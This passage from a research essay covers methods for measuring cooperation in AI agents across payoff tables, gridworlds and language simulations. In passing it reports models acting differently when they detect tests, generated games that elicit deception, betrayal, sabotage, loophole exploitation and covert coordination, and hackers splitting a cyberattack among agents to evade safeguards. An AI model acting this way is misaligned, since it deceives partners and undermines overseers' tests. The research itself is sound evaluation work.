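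Survival time is ambiguous in another way, because a run also ends as soon as one villager starves. Some groups that started with altruistic norms, mostly groups of smaller models, caught too little to feed themselves. Their runs ended early, and survival time alone doesn't distinguish them from runs in which the group emptied the lake.

### Unwilling, confused or incapable

The main objection to rich environments is that a bad result has too many possible causes. In one of the Haggling games in the Concordia contest, a merchant called Ivy Mossheart wanted to buy fruit from another merchant, Rosalind, and resell it in her own town. She offered three coins and seven pence, praised the fruit, and suggested that they look for a price that suited them both, but they never reached a deal. Perhaps Ivy wouldn't pay more because she wanted a bigger profit. Perhaps she didn't understand that a slightly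 worse price would still have left her better off than no deal, or she understood it but couldn't persuade Rosalind to come down. Or perhaps no buyer could have persuaded Rosalind. A score based on whether they made a deal would be the same in all these cases.

Reading the transcript doesn't settle the question. Smith and colleagues had a language model summarise the agents' behaviour, and the summary attributed "cooperative intent" to Ivy. But the quotations cited as evidence are mostly polite phrases, and contestants reported that the agents' words often didn't match their actions.

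Successful deals can be just as ambiguous. In the summary of another game, a seller called Maeve Parsnipvale received praise for reaching a pragmatic agreement. Maeve had said she paid two coins for each apple, yet she offered them for one and a half and then for one and a quarter. She was either selling at a loss or bluffing about her costs, which would be competent haggling.

Defenders of rich environments can reply that an agent can be judged by its results across many games, which rule out some explanations that a single game leaves open. If the agent playing Ivy also failed to buy from generous sellers, Rosalind's stubbornness would no longer be a good explanation. If it made fair deals in Haggling but couldn't win anyone over in the strike or the village alliance, poor persuasion would be a more likely cause than selfishness. If it did well among copies of itself but badly as a visitor,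 it probably understood the game but had trouble adapting to other players' conventions.

Tešić and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a statistical model and applied it to the 2023 Melting Pot contest. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it demanded, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. For each contest entry, the model estimates a probability of success for each of seven abilities, plus a base rate that replaces that probability when a scenario doesn't demand the ability. Multiplying the seven resulting numbers gives the expected score, from 0 to 1. An entry with a base rate of 0.95 has an expected score of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario that demands none of the abilities. If a scenario demands only reciprocity and the entry's probability for reciprocity is 0.6, the expected score is 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.44. Tešić and colleagues estimated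 the entries' abilities by finding the values that best explained their actual scores.

In their analysis, the contest's higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, so they did especially well in scenarios that didn't demand social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates than their rivals for reciprocity and for following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation, which would mean that the ranking was a poor guide to how cooperative the entries were.

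This method can separate two causes only if some scenarios involve one without the other. The organisers of the Melting Pot contest used 16 labels, but three of them (partner choice, time pressure and ostracism) applied to exactly the same scenarios, so the scores couldn't separate their effects. For several entries, the labels predicted the scores poorly. The estimates also show what an entry achieved but not why. An agent that knows how to reciprocate but prefers not to would get the same low estimate for reciprocity as one that never learned how. Adding more scenarios that demand reciprocity wouldn't help, because both agents would do badly in all of them. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change what the agent gains by reciprocating, or instruct it to reciprocate, while keeping the rest of the scenario the same.

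## The case for linking levels, and how a ladder is built

A payoff table lets researchers change only what an agent gains by reciprocating, while a rich simulation lets them test whether the agent still reciprocates with a talkative stranger. A complexity ladder is meant to let them do both with the same agents, by connecting the table to the simulation through intermediate versions of the game that differ in known ways.

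Each level above the payoff table adds something specific, such as a map or a conversation. If the agent's behaviour changes when the conversation is added, researchers know where to look for the cause. If it stays the same at every level, explanations that fit only one level become less plausible. For example, an agent might defect in the payoff table because it is repeating textbook advice, or after a long conversation because it has lost track of what was said. If it defects in both, and also in a gridworld where nobody talks, it more likely has a general tendency to defect.

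This inference works only if the levels have different weaknesses. Suppose one result in five at each level is an artefact, produced mostly by the test setup rather than the incentives. If the artefacts at three levels have unrelated causes, all three results will be artefacts in only one case in 125. But if a sentence in a shared prompt causes all of them, the chance is still one in five, so agreement between the levels adds no evidence.

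Shared causes are easy to overlook. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the program records a defection if it can't read a model's answer after one retry. Han and colleagues apply a similar rule after three failed attempts, but require that it decide no more than 2% of moves. If every level of a ladder used such a rule without a limit, a model that formatted its answers badly would look like a consistent defector.

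Disagreement between levels is harder to interpret. If an agent cooperates 80% of the time in the table and 30% of the time in the simulation, something that differs between the two affects its behaviour, but the ladder doesn't show which figure is accurate. The agent may be reciting a learned answer in the table, or it may be confused in the simulation. Both figures may also be accurate, because the agent may behave differently in the two situations.

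### From the laboratory to the field

Economists have had a similar debate about experiments on people. Harrison and List's *Field experiments* (2004) classified experiments into four types by how closely they resemble everyday economic life. It warned against treating field experiments as laboratory experiments with less control, because an artificial task can itself distort what people do. List's *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026) describes the four types as follows.

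| Type of experiment | Participants | Task | Do they know about the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Usually students | Built by the researcher | Yes |
| Artefactual field | People from the market of interest | Built by the researcher | Yes |
| Framed field | People from the market of interest | Real work or trade, with real stakes | Yes |
| Natural field | People from the market of interest | Their everyday activity | No |

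List gives four reasons why a laboratory result may differ from a natural field result. The participants are different, the setting is artificial, people know that someone is watching, and only some people agree to take part. Moving down the table removes the first reason, then the second, and then the last two together, since people who don't know about a study can't decline to join it. Levitt and List (2008), in *Field Experiments in Economics*, had already described field experiments as a bridge that researchers build by systematically relaxing laboratory controls.

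One of List's examples shows why the steps in between matter. The winner's curse is the tendency for the highest bidder in an auction to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value, and so to pay too much. Students in laboratory auctions often suffered from it. Professional bidders did too in the same artificial auction, but they avoided it when the experiment resembled the auctions they knew from work. Testing professionals in the artificial auction showed that experience helps only in a familiar format. Without that test, researchers comparing students in the laboratory with professionals at work might have concluded that experience cures the winner's curse.

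List argues that agreement across all four types supports a much stronger claim than any one of them could, and that disagreement shows where a finding stops applying. But List warns against treating the results as rival estimates of one quantity. For example, there is no single true rate of human generosity to find in the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Around 60% to 80% of people give something in standard laboratory versions, but over 95% gave nothing in an experiment where they had earned the money and were fully anonymous.

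The comparison with economics is limited because the top level of an AI ladder is usually another simulation, which the agent may recognise as a test. A natural field experiment takes place in the market that the economist wants to understand, so its result is a natural reference point for results from other experiments. The AI equivalent would vary the conditions for agents that are already doing real work. Without such an experiment, there is no special reason to trust results from the most realistic level over those from the other levels.

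### One algorithm in several games

In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) tested one family of algorithms first on payoff tables, then in a longer game and then on a robot. They began with S++, which computes a set of strategies from a game's description and switches between those that seem able to earn a target payoff, which it adjusts with experience. They compared it with 24 other algorithms on 144 types of two-player game, and it was the only one that did well on every measure. In one test, copies of S++ quickly learned to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

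S++ didn't cooperate reliably with people, so Crandall and colleagues extended it to send and understand simple messages. In a study with 66 people and three repeated games, allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the algorithm.

Crandall and colleagues then used a game in which two players take turns choosing from nine blocks until each has three. One fair outcome gives each player 18 points. Over repeated games, the players can do better by alternating who collects the best set, which earns one player 40 points and the other 10, an average of 25. An early version of the talking algorithm, which sent messages but did not respond to them, earned substantially more with people when messages were allowed. They also put this version on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to play the block game with people.

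Talking therefore helped in both the payoff tables and the block game. But the block game has different incentives from the three table games, and the algorithm differed slightly. The work is a precedent for moving an agent between levels, but not for keeping the incentives fixed.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, kept the incentives much more similar across levels. Their agents propose actions, and the proposals become binding if everyone agrees. Zhu and colleagues first tested this in a Prisoner's Dilemma table and then on a line of cells, where two agents start at opposite ends. At each step, an agent gains 1 point for every cell it has advanced towards the other's end, and the other agent loses 2. If each agent can only be in its starting cell or one cell forward, both get 0 when neither has advanced and −1 when both have. If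 only one has advanced, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. These are the payoffs in their table with 1 added to each. Agents that could make binding commitments learned to cooperate at both levels, while agents that learned independently without them did not cooperate at either.

That study covers two levels and doesn't involve language. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) also covers two levels, comparing how language models behave in six economic games with how well they work in teams on scientific tasks. No published study appears to have tested the same agents on the same game as a payoff table, a gridworld and a language simulation.

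### A Prisoner's Dilemma in seven versions

Such a study could start from the Prisoner's Dilemma in the opening example, where T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the most realistic version, two traders each pack three apples into a sealed crate and then swap crates. They have agreed to send good apples, but either can send rotten ones. The table below shows how to build this version from the original game by adding one feature at a time.

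| Version | What it adds | What counts as cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Payoff table | Nothing yet | Choosing to cooperate |
| 2. Three picks | Time: the agent picks green or red three times | Picking green at least twice |
| 3. Grid with a wall | Space: the agent walks to the objects, out of its partner's sight | Collecting at least two green objects |
| 4. Grid without the wall | Partial observation: each agent sees nearby cells, sometimes including its partner | The same |
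| 5. Grid with messages | Talk | The same, whatever the agent says |
| 6. Apple market | Story: green and red objects become good and rotten apples | Packing at least two good apples |
| 7. Apple market with unknown prices | Hidden payoffs | The same |

Versions 1, 3 and 6 are the three familiar levels: a payoff table, a gridworld and a language simulation. In all three, a program counts each agent's choices and looks up both payoffs in the same table. If a trader packs two good apples and one rotten one, and its partner packs three rotten ones, the trader gets 0 and the partner gets 5.

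Details of the grid can accidentally change the incentives. If the red objects were closer, defecting would take less effort, so the grid needs equal numbers of both colours at equal distances. The timing of rewards also matters if agents discount later rewards. If the program rewards everyone at step 20 and the discount factor is 0.99, each payoff is worth about 82% of its original value. The payoffs become 4.09, 2.45, 0.82 and 0, and the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. If defectors could collect their reward early, discounting would favour defection.

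The wall in version 3 keeps the agents' choices independent, as they are in the table. Removing it is a separate step because traders who can watch each other can respond to what their partner has collected so far, and some strategies will then earn different amounts.

Hidden payoffs are harder to add without changing something else. Agents can discover what an exchange is worth only by making several, and repetition alone can make cooperation worthwhile. To find the effect of hiding the payoffs, researchers would have to compare version 7 with a repeated apple market whose payoffs the agents know.

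Even a sensible scoring rule can affect the results. An agent that always tries to cooperate but picks the wrong option one time in ten will cooperate 90% of the time in the table. In version 2, the same agent will count as a cooperator 97% of the time, because it needs only two green picks out of three. Researchers can estimate this kind of error by instructing an agent to cooperate and counting how often it fails.

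They also have to check that the grid still produces the payoffs in the table and that the story leaves the agents with the same choice. Even when the payoffs match, behaviour may differ. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) built eight gridworld versions of the Stag Hunt and found that versions with the same payoff table could lead learning agents to very different strategies.

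### Keeping everything else the same

When researchers move from a grid to an apple market, they can easily change more than they intended. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulation into four parts: the environment, the agents, the engine that decides who acts and when, and the evaluation. Only the environment is supposed to differ in the apple market, but if researchers build it with new software, they might also give the agents a longer memory, make them act in turn instead of simultaneously, and ask a language model to judge who cooperated. Any of these changes could raise or lower the cooperation rate.

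Sarangi and colleagues recommend writing down, for each hypothesis, what will vary, what will stay fixed and which measurements will count as evidence. For the step from version 4 to version 5, the hypothesis might be that messages raise cooperation by at least ten percentage points, with the model, its instructions, its memory, its partner and the scoring all unchanged. The instructions need to stay the same because their wording can affect how agents behave. In one of the team's tests, a simulation of social media posts, rewording the instruction for how to act produced a wider range of differences between agents than replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4o did.

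Keeping the agent the same is easiest with a language model, since researchers can use the same model and settings throughout. Agents that learn by trial and error usually need training in each environment, because an agent trained to choose between two buttons can't move around a grid. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, only the learning method carried over between levels. That kind of ladder can show whether a training method reliably leads to cooperation, but not whether one trained agent has a stable disposition.

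It is also difficult to keep partners the same across levels. If each agent plays against a copy of itself, its score depends on both players' choices, and both may change with the level. Pairing every agent with the same reference model makes comparisons between agents fairer, but the reference model may cooperate more when it can talk. Researchers could decide in advance whether the partner will cooperate in each run, and use a language model only to write its messages. This would be less realistic, but every agent would face the same mix of cooperators and defectors at every level.

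### Three kinds of persistence

A claim that behaviour persists from one level to the next can mean three things. The average may persist, so that a group of agents cooperates about as often at each level. The ranking may persist, so that the agent that cooperates most in the matrix game also cooperates most in the simulation. Or the response to incentives may persist, so that the same change in payoffs shifts behaviour in the same direction and by a similar amount at each level.

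The average cooperation rate can change without the ranking changing, and vice versa, as in the invented rates below. In the first case, the average falls at every level but the ranking stays the same.

| First invented case | Payoff table | Gridworld | Language simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 65% | 40% |
| Agent B | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Agent C | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Average | 75% | 50% | 25% |

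In the second case, the average holds but the ranking ends up reversed.

| Second invented case | Payoff table | Gridworld | Language simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent C | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, a company that wants the most cooperative of the three agents could safely choose A based on the payoff table, although the table would badly overstate how often A cooperates. In the second case, the same choice would give it the least cooperative agent in the language simulation. A still leads in the gridworld, so whatever reversed the order was introduced between the gridworld and the language simulation. The researchers could look next at versions 4 and 5.

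Neither table shows whether responses to incentives persist. To find out, researchers could lower T from 5 to 4, which weakens the temptation but leaves the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose this raises A's cooperation in the first case by 8 points in the matrix game, 7 in the gridworld and 9 in the simulation. A's response to the incentive then persists, even though its cooperation rate falls by more than half across the three levels. Of the three kinds of persistence, this one matters most to someone who wants to know whether a penalty for cheating will work.

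Real studies have found similar gaps. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) put language models into the same network of Prisoner's Dilemmas that people had played in an earlier experiment. The models resembled the human players as a group but not as individuals. A response seen in one game also may not appear in another. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, many models began to cooperate once the similarity was high enough, and they adjusted predictably when the payoffs changed. In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, the similarity score made a difference mostly when it was low, and with more than two players cooperation became very hard to get this way.

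Before running anything, researchers should choose the kind of persistence they are testing and the result that would count against it. Otherwise they can almost always find some way in which the levels agree. For the average, they might require the rates to stay within ten points of each other. For the response, they might require an effect in the same direction and at least half as large. A test of ranking needs enough agents to make a chance match unlikely. Three agents can finish in only six orders, so three levels would produce the same order by chance once in 36 tries. With five agents, the chance is about one in 14,000.

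### Agent, level and interaction

Statisticians have a standard way to separate these patterns. They write each cooperation rate as a sum:

rate = overall average + agent effect + level effect + interaction + noise

The agent effect is how far an agent's average is above or below the overall average, and the level effect is the same measure for a level. The interaction is what remains for a particular agent at a particular level after accounting for both effects and chance variation.

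In the first invented case, the overall average is 50%. Agent A's average is 65%, so its effect is +15, and the language simulation's average is 25%, so its effect is −25. Adding both effects to the overall average gives 50 + 15 − 25 = 40, which is A's rate in the simulation. All nine rates fit this pattern, so the interaction is zero. Squaring the effects and summing them separately for levels and agents shows that 74% of the variation is due to the level and 26% to the agent.

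In the second case, the level effects are all zero. Agent A averages 53%, so its predicted rate in the simulation is also 53%, but its actual rate is 20%, which makes the interaction −33 points. Across the whole table, interactions account for 98% of the variation, and differences between the agents' averages account for less than 2%.

So a large level effect doesn't change a ranking, because it raises or lowers every agent equally. Only an interaction can reverse the order, but it doesn't always do so. If every agent moved closer to 50% in the simulation, the calculation would show an interaction while the order stayed the same.

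With real data, researchers must run each agent several times at each level. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which uses the same method to study language models that grade other models, notes that a single run per combination can't separate the interaction from noise. More runs also make the estimates more precise. In the second invented case, A leads C by 20 points in the gridworld. With 50 runs each, that gap would be only about twice its standard error, so repeating the experiment could easily produce a much smaller or larger gap. With 200 runs each, it would be about four times its standard error.

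The size of the interaction between real models and real levels is mostly unknown, but related measurements vary widely. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memories, using five prompt formats. Among the five models that gave enough usable answers for the main analysis, 87.6% of the variation between models depended on the prompt format, and only 12.4% would have remained if the format changed. Chance could account for some of this, but in simulated data with no format effect, the format-dependent share was at most 36.5% in 95% of cases. Hung had decided in advance to count a result within the simulated range as no effect.

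Hung measured what models say they prefer, but what they do may be steadier. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested models in two versions of the Centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. The choice of model affected behaviour more than the version of the game or the type of prompt did. Han and colleagues' results fall in between. When they multiplied the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, most of the variation came from differences between models and from differences in how models reacted to the new scale. All of these tests stayed within one level, and moving from a payoff table to a conversation changes much more than a new prompt format or payoff scale does.

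### What an extra level costs

Suppose researchers want to run ten models 200 times each. A game played from a payoff table might take a single call to the model, for 2,000 calls in total. In an apple market, a trader might need 30 calls to walk around, talk and pack its crate, which brings the total to 60,000. Later calls are also longer, because the model usually has to reread the conversation so far. Researchers also have to build each environment and check its incentives.

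It would be cheaper to run the payoff table many more times, but that would answer a different question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that repetition reduces random error within one design, while the effects of the design itself shrink only when researchers combine several designs. The same applies to an estimate of how cooperative an agent is in general. Its expected squared error is roughly

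I²/L + S²/N

where L is the number of levels, N is the total number of games, I is the typical size of the interaction and S is the variation between single games. Suppose I is 15 percentage points and S is 50. After 1,000 games at one level, the estimate will typically be off by about 15 points, and further games will hardly improve it. With just 51 games, 17 at each of three levels, it will be off by about 11. This assumes that the three levels are a fair sample of the situations that matter, which is generous to a ladder whose levels all share one game.

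Three levels may also be too few. Hung's five prompt formats together had a reliability of 0.348 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. If the levels of a ladder agreed as poorly as those formats did, three levels would have a reliability of about 0.24. Nobody is likely to build 38 levels, so a ladder can give a reliable general ranking of agents only if the interaction is much smaller than the one Hung found. A ladder could still show which features change behaviour, because that takes fewer levels.

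Adding features one at a time greatly reduces the number of versions to test. Six features that can each be present or absent allow up to 64 combinations, while the ladder above has only seven versions. Sarangi and colleagues consider exhaustive testing of simulation designs infeasible because of the resources it would take. But the ladder tests each feature only in combination with the ones added before it. If messages helped only when the agents also had a story, the step from version 4 to version 5 would show no effect, and researchers would wrongly credit the whole improvement to the story in version 6. They can guard against this by running a few extra tests in a different order, such as adding messages directly to the payoff table.

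Researchers with a small budget could begin by testing only the two ends of the ladder, the payoff table and the apple market in version 6. If the results differ, they can test a version halfway between and continue in whichever half contains the change. If only one of the five steps caused the change, this takes at most three more versions. If the results at the two ends agree, testing the versions in between is less urgent, although two features with opposite effects could have cancelled out.

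## The case for measuring properties of agents instead

Whether researchers use small games, rich environments or a ladder, they put agents in a dilemma and record how often the agents cooperate. Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that researchers should measure properties of the agents instead.

Some of Tilli's reasons to distrust cooperation rates were covered in earlier sections: results from simple games may not generalise, complex games are hard to interpret, and language models' behaviour depends on a game's wording, and the famous games are probably in their training data. Tilli adds that models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and that an agent may cooperate by accident because it is too bad at strategy to pursue its goals. Tilli warns that accidental cooperation could be falsely reassuring,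 since a more capable agent might not cooperate at all.

### Are the agents still poor strategists?

Tilli's evidence that agents are not very strategic comes from *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had four models play ten games, ten times each, and recorded how often the players reached a Nash equilibrium. When the players had no discussion beforehand, GPT-4o averaged 32% and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, averaged 78%.

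Even in 2024, the best model, o1, was a competent strategist. In five of the games the players took turns, so they could find the equilibrium by reasoning backwards from the end. o1 reached it in 98% of those trials and GPT-4o in 14%. Of o1's 22 failures, 18 came in the Stag Hunt and two other games with more than one equilibrium, where players who can't talk have no sure way to settle on the same one.

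Hua and colleagues also counted mutual cooperation as a failure. Their Prisoner's Dilemma used the payoffs from the opening example. When the players could talk first, every model except o1 switched from almost always defecting to mostly cooperating. Hua and colleagues attribute this to undue trust in the other player's words, although two players who cooperated each earned 3 points, compared with 1 if both defected.

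The best models of 2026 are much stronger. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate new card betting games, so that models could not have memorised the solutions. In the 27 games the researchers could solve exactly, five leading models broke even against equilibrium play. For 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions, no other move would have been better.

These card games are zero-sum, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Each match was also a single deal, which left little chance to learn about an opponent. But the models' ranking closely matched their ranking on six other games, including a market and a negotiation, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

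In social dilemmas, strategic skill no longer explains much of the difference between models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, eight of nine models defected essentially every time in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the 2024 study, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. Affonso's 25 models competed similarly but cooperated very differently. Affonso attributes the shared skill to the text that models learn from and the differences in cooperation to how each developer trains them.

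So Tilli's premise is out of date for leading models in short games. That removes one objection to those games, but it also gives Tilli's proposal something clearer to measure, because the models differ in more than skill. It is still unknown whether the models pursue goals as consistently through weeks of negotiation, and none of these studies tested it.

### Two kinds of study and five clusters of properties

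Tilli wants some studies to measure how strongly an agent has a property, and cites as an example a set of questions that test how well models reason about decision theory. Other studies would measure how that property affects interactions. Tilli's example is the added sentence about overuse that made the simulated fishery last longer.

Tilli's list of properties grew out of a 2025 workshop with experts from universities and industry.

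| Cluster | Properties | An example of what to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motivations | Alignment, altruism, positional preferences, impartiality, discounting of future rewards | Would the agent pay to make a rival worse off? |
| Modelling itself and others | Theory of mind, judging trustworthiness, self-awareness, default assumptions about others | Can it tell an honest partner from a dishonest one? |
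| Communication and commitments | Transparency, credibility, trustworthiness, persuasiveness, coerciveness, deception | Does it keep a promise that has become expensive? |
| Norms | Accountability, normative competence, normative compliance, punishing violations against others, establishing institutions | Can it work out the local rules, and does it follow them? |
| Strategy | Goal-directedness, consistency, decision theory, finding equilibria, finding Pareto improvements, assessing coalitions, exploitability | Does it look for deals that benefit everyone? |

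Tilli doesn't claim that all these properties are desirable. Whether a property helps depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent. Many properties overlap, and some need splitting. Norm-following, for example, covers both an agent that follows a norm only to avoid punishment and one that follows it even when nobody would punish a violation.

Studying one property at a time should make it easier to control for wording and reasoning ability. Researchers can test the property in many different tasks without making any of them very complex, and Tilli expects some of these tasks to be hard to recognise as tests.

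### What it takes to measure a disposition

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, explain what measuring such a property would require. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though nothing is happening to it, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. In the same way, an agent is trustworthy if it would keep its promises under temptation, whether or not anyone ever tempts it. Voudouris and colleagues write the quantity to measure as

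p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π stands for the conditions and θ for the relevant characteristics of the agent. If the conditions make a task harder or easier, the measurement concerns a capability. If they make a behaviour more or less attractive, it concerns a propensity.

Researchers first have to specify the system they are measuring, since a model with safety filters may behave differently from the same model without them. They then have to do three things:

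1. Propose which conditions cause the behaviour to change.
2. Define and measure those conditions independently of how the agent behaves.
3. Vary the conditions and map how the probability of the behaviour changes.

A benchmark average skips these steps. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to measuring the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips eight indicators into the cup, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, finds that five react, and reports a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but the score would also depend on which indicators happened to be available. Voudouris and colleagues are equally critical of red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave, because it covers only a small and unusual set of conditions.

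Trustworthiness is an example of how the three steps could work. Tilli describes it as keeping commitments even when this leaves the agent worse off, and avoiding commitments that the agent may be unable to keep. In the apple market from the previous section, both traders could promise to send good apples. The researchers might propose that agents break this promise more often when they gain more by doing so. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets T instead of 3, so the gain is T − 3. T can take any value between 3 and 6 without changing the type of game, so the researchers can choose five gains before any agent plays. The rates below are invented.

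| Gain from breaking the promise | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D keeps its promise | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent E keeps its promise | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 50% |

The two agents have the same average, but E is fairly reliable when the temptation is small, while D is unreliable at every level. Raising the penalty for cheating would probably improve E's behaviour but not D's.

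The researchers would also need a version without promises. If E sends good apples just as often when it has promised nothing, the table measures its general cooperativeness rather than its trustworthiness. They should check that E remembers what it promised.

Other studies could then put agents with known response curves into groups. Greater trustworthiness might help a group keep to a fishing limit, but it might also help sellers keep to a price-fixing agreement.

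### Does a ladder meet the three requirements?

A ladder that adds one feature at a time meets the first requirement, because each step tests the hypothesis that the new feature affects behaviour. The second requirement is harder to meet. Payoffs, the number of messages and the distance an agent can see have natural scales, but "gridworld" and "language simulation" each name a bundle of features, and there is no obvious way to measure how far apart they are.

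Whether a ladder meets the third requirement depends on how researchers use it. If they average an agent's cooperation rates over the levels, they repeat the mistake with the tea, and the error calculated in the previous section was for exactly this kind of average. If they vary the temptation at every level instead, they get a response curve for each level and can check whether the curves agree. This tests whether the agent's responses to incentives persist across levels, so a ladder designed this way can measure a disposition with respect to payoffs. It can also show whether talk or a story changes the curve, even if those features can't be put on a scale.

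The statistical model that Tešić and colleagues applied to the Melting Pot contest partly meets the requirements. Its labels don't depend on the scores, but they record only whether a scenario demands an ability, not how much of it.

### Generating games from a behaviour

Designing separate tests for every property on Tilli's list would take a lot of work. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that automates much of it. A user describes a behaviour, such as betrayal, and a language model divides it into as many as 15 narrower behaviours. The system selects suitable games from a catalogue of 135 or invents new ones. It then changes the rules, the opponents or the player's instructions to create an opportunity for the behaviour, and a coding agent builds the result. In one family of betrayal games, a partner relies on the player's promise to cooperate, so the player can build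 trust and then defect in a late round.

Gu and colleagues tested five models on 204 scenarios covering six behaviours, with three attempts per scenario. A language model judged whether the player had tried the behaviour, and automatic checks of the game's records could add cases the judge missed. For 57 scenarios, they could also compare the modified game with a matching control.

| Behaviour | Games in which the player tried it | Change from the control, in percentage points (95% interval) |
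|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 79.6% | +14.7 (−2.7 to 35.1) |
| Deception | 54.8% | +5.9 (−4.5 to 17.6) |
| Betrayal | 49.7% | +9.4 (−15.2 to 31.9) |
| Sabotage | 43.1% | +16.0 (2.0 to 32.0) |
| Exploiting loopholes | 30.3% | +20.0 (1.1 to 44.4) |
| Covert coordination | 13.3% | −0.2 (−4.3 to 3.8) |
| Average | 45.2% | +10.9 (4.2 to 18.1) |

The middle column shows how often models behaved in a certain way in games built to encourage that behavior, after Gu and colleagues had told them to play to win, so it doesn't measure propensities. The last column is closer to what Voudouris and colleagues ask for, because it shows the effect of a change in conditions. But it compares only two conditions, and most scenarios changed several things at once. The interval for betrayal is so wide that the changes could have made betrayal much more common or somewhat rarer.

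Gu and colleagues also tried to predict what models would do in 16 new games from a description of the rules. Their best predictor, a language model that had seen 16 examples, had an average squared error of 0.197, compared with 0.214 for always guessing the usual rate for each behaviour. With so few games, the difference could easily be chance, so although Fig can produce tests quickly, it hasn't yet shown which conditions matter.

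### A property has to be measured somewhere

Defenders of ladders can reply that a test of trustworthiness is also an environment, with the same problems as any other. In one of Fig's generated games, a player repeatedly mistook the number of occupants in a berth for a payoff, and concluded that an ally had defected when another player had entered the same berth. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that results from games may not generalise to the real world. An agent that keeps its promises about apples might break them in a supply contract, so trustworthiness scores need to be tested for transfer, just as cooperation rates do. Using many different tasks, as Tilli suggests, helps only if the tasks have different weaknesses, which is also true of the levels of a ladder.

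Each agent's properties may also not be enough to predict what a group will do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe pair. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a real case in which hackers got around safeguards by dividing a cyberattack among several agents. A later version of Tilli's argument, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, responds to this kind of problem by including properties that appear only when an agent interacts with others. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the link from individual properties to group outcomes as one of the topics it offers to fund in *The Science of Agent Networks*.

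Tilli acknowledges that the list may omit or misdefine an important property, and would still use simulations to test whether agents with known properties interact as predicted. When a prediction fails, a ladder could help locate the error. In the invented example, agent E keeps its promise 30% of the time when the gain from breaking it is 2. If two copies of E choose independently, both should keep their promises in 9% of exchanges. Suppose the researchers find about 9% in the payoff table and in the grid with a wall, but 40% once the traders can see each other. E's response to temptation would then not fully describe its trustworthiness, and the researchers could next test how E reacts to a partner it can see keeping its promise.

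## Whether the same game survives the move into a gridworld

The game must stay the same from one level to the next for a complexity ladder to show where behaviour changes. Researchers write the four payoffs, R, S, T and P, directly into a payoff table, but they have to measure them in a gridworld, where the payoffs depend on how quickly apples grow, how far the agents have to walk and how skilfully they play.

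### Payoffs of whole policies

Leibo and colleagues worked out how to do this when they defined the sequential social dilemma in 2017. Their definition combines a Markov game with two sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, that have no policy in common. Researchers pick a policy for each player, run the game from a chosen starting state and add up each player's rewards, giving less weight to later ones:

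V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is the discount factor. The average of V over many runs is the player's long-run payoff. This payoff is R if both players use cooperative policies and P if both use defecting ones. If only one player uses a cooperative policy, that player gets S and the other gets T. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting table an empirical payoff matrix. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if the four payoffs meet the conditions for a social dilemma from at least one starting state.

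Suppose two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and the aggressive one spends its first 20 steps driving the other away. The rates below are invented.

| Payoff | Who gets it | Apples | Value if γ = 0.99 | Value if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Each of two peaceful agents | One every 10 steps, from the start | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| S | A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one | One every 50 steps, from the start | 2.5 | 1.0 |
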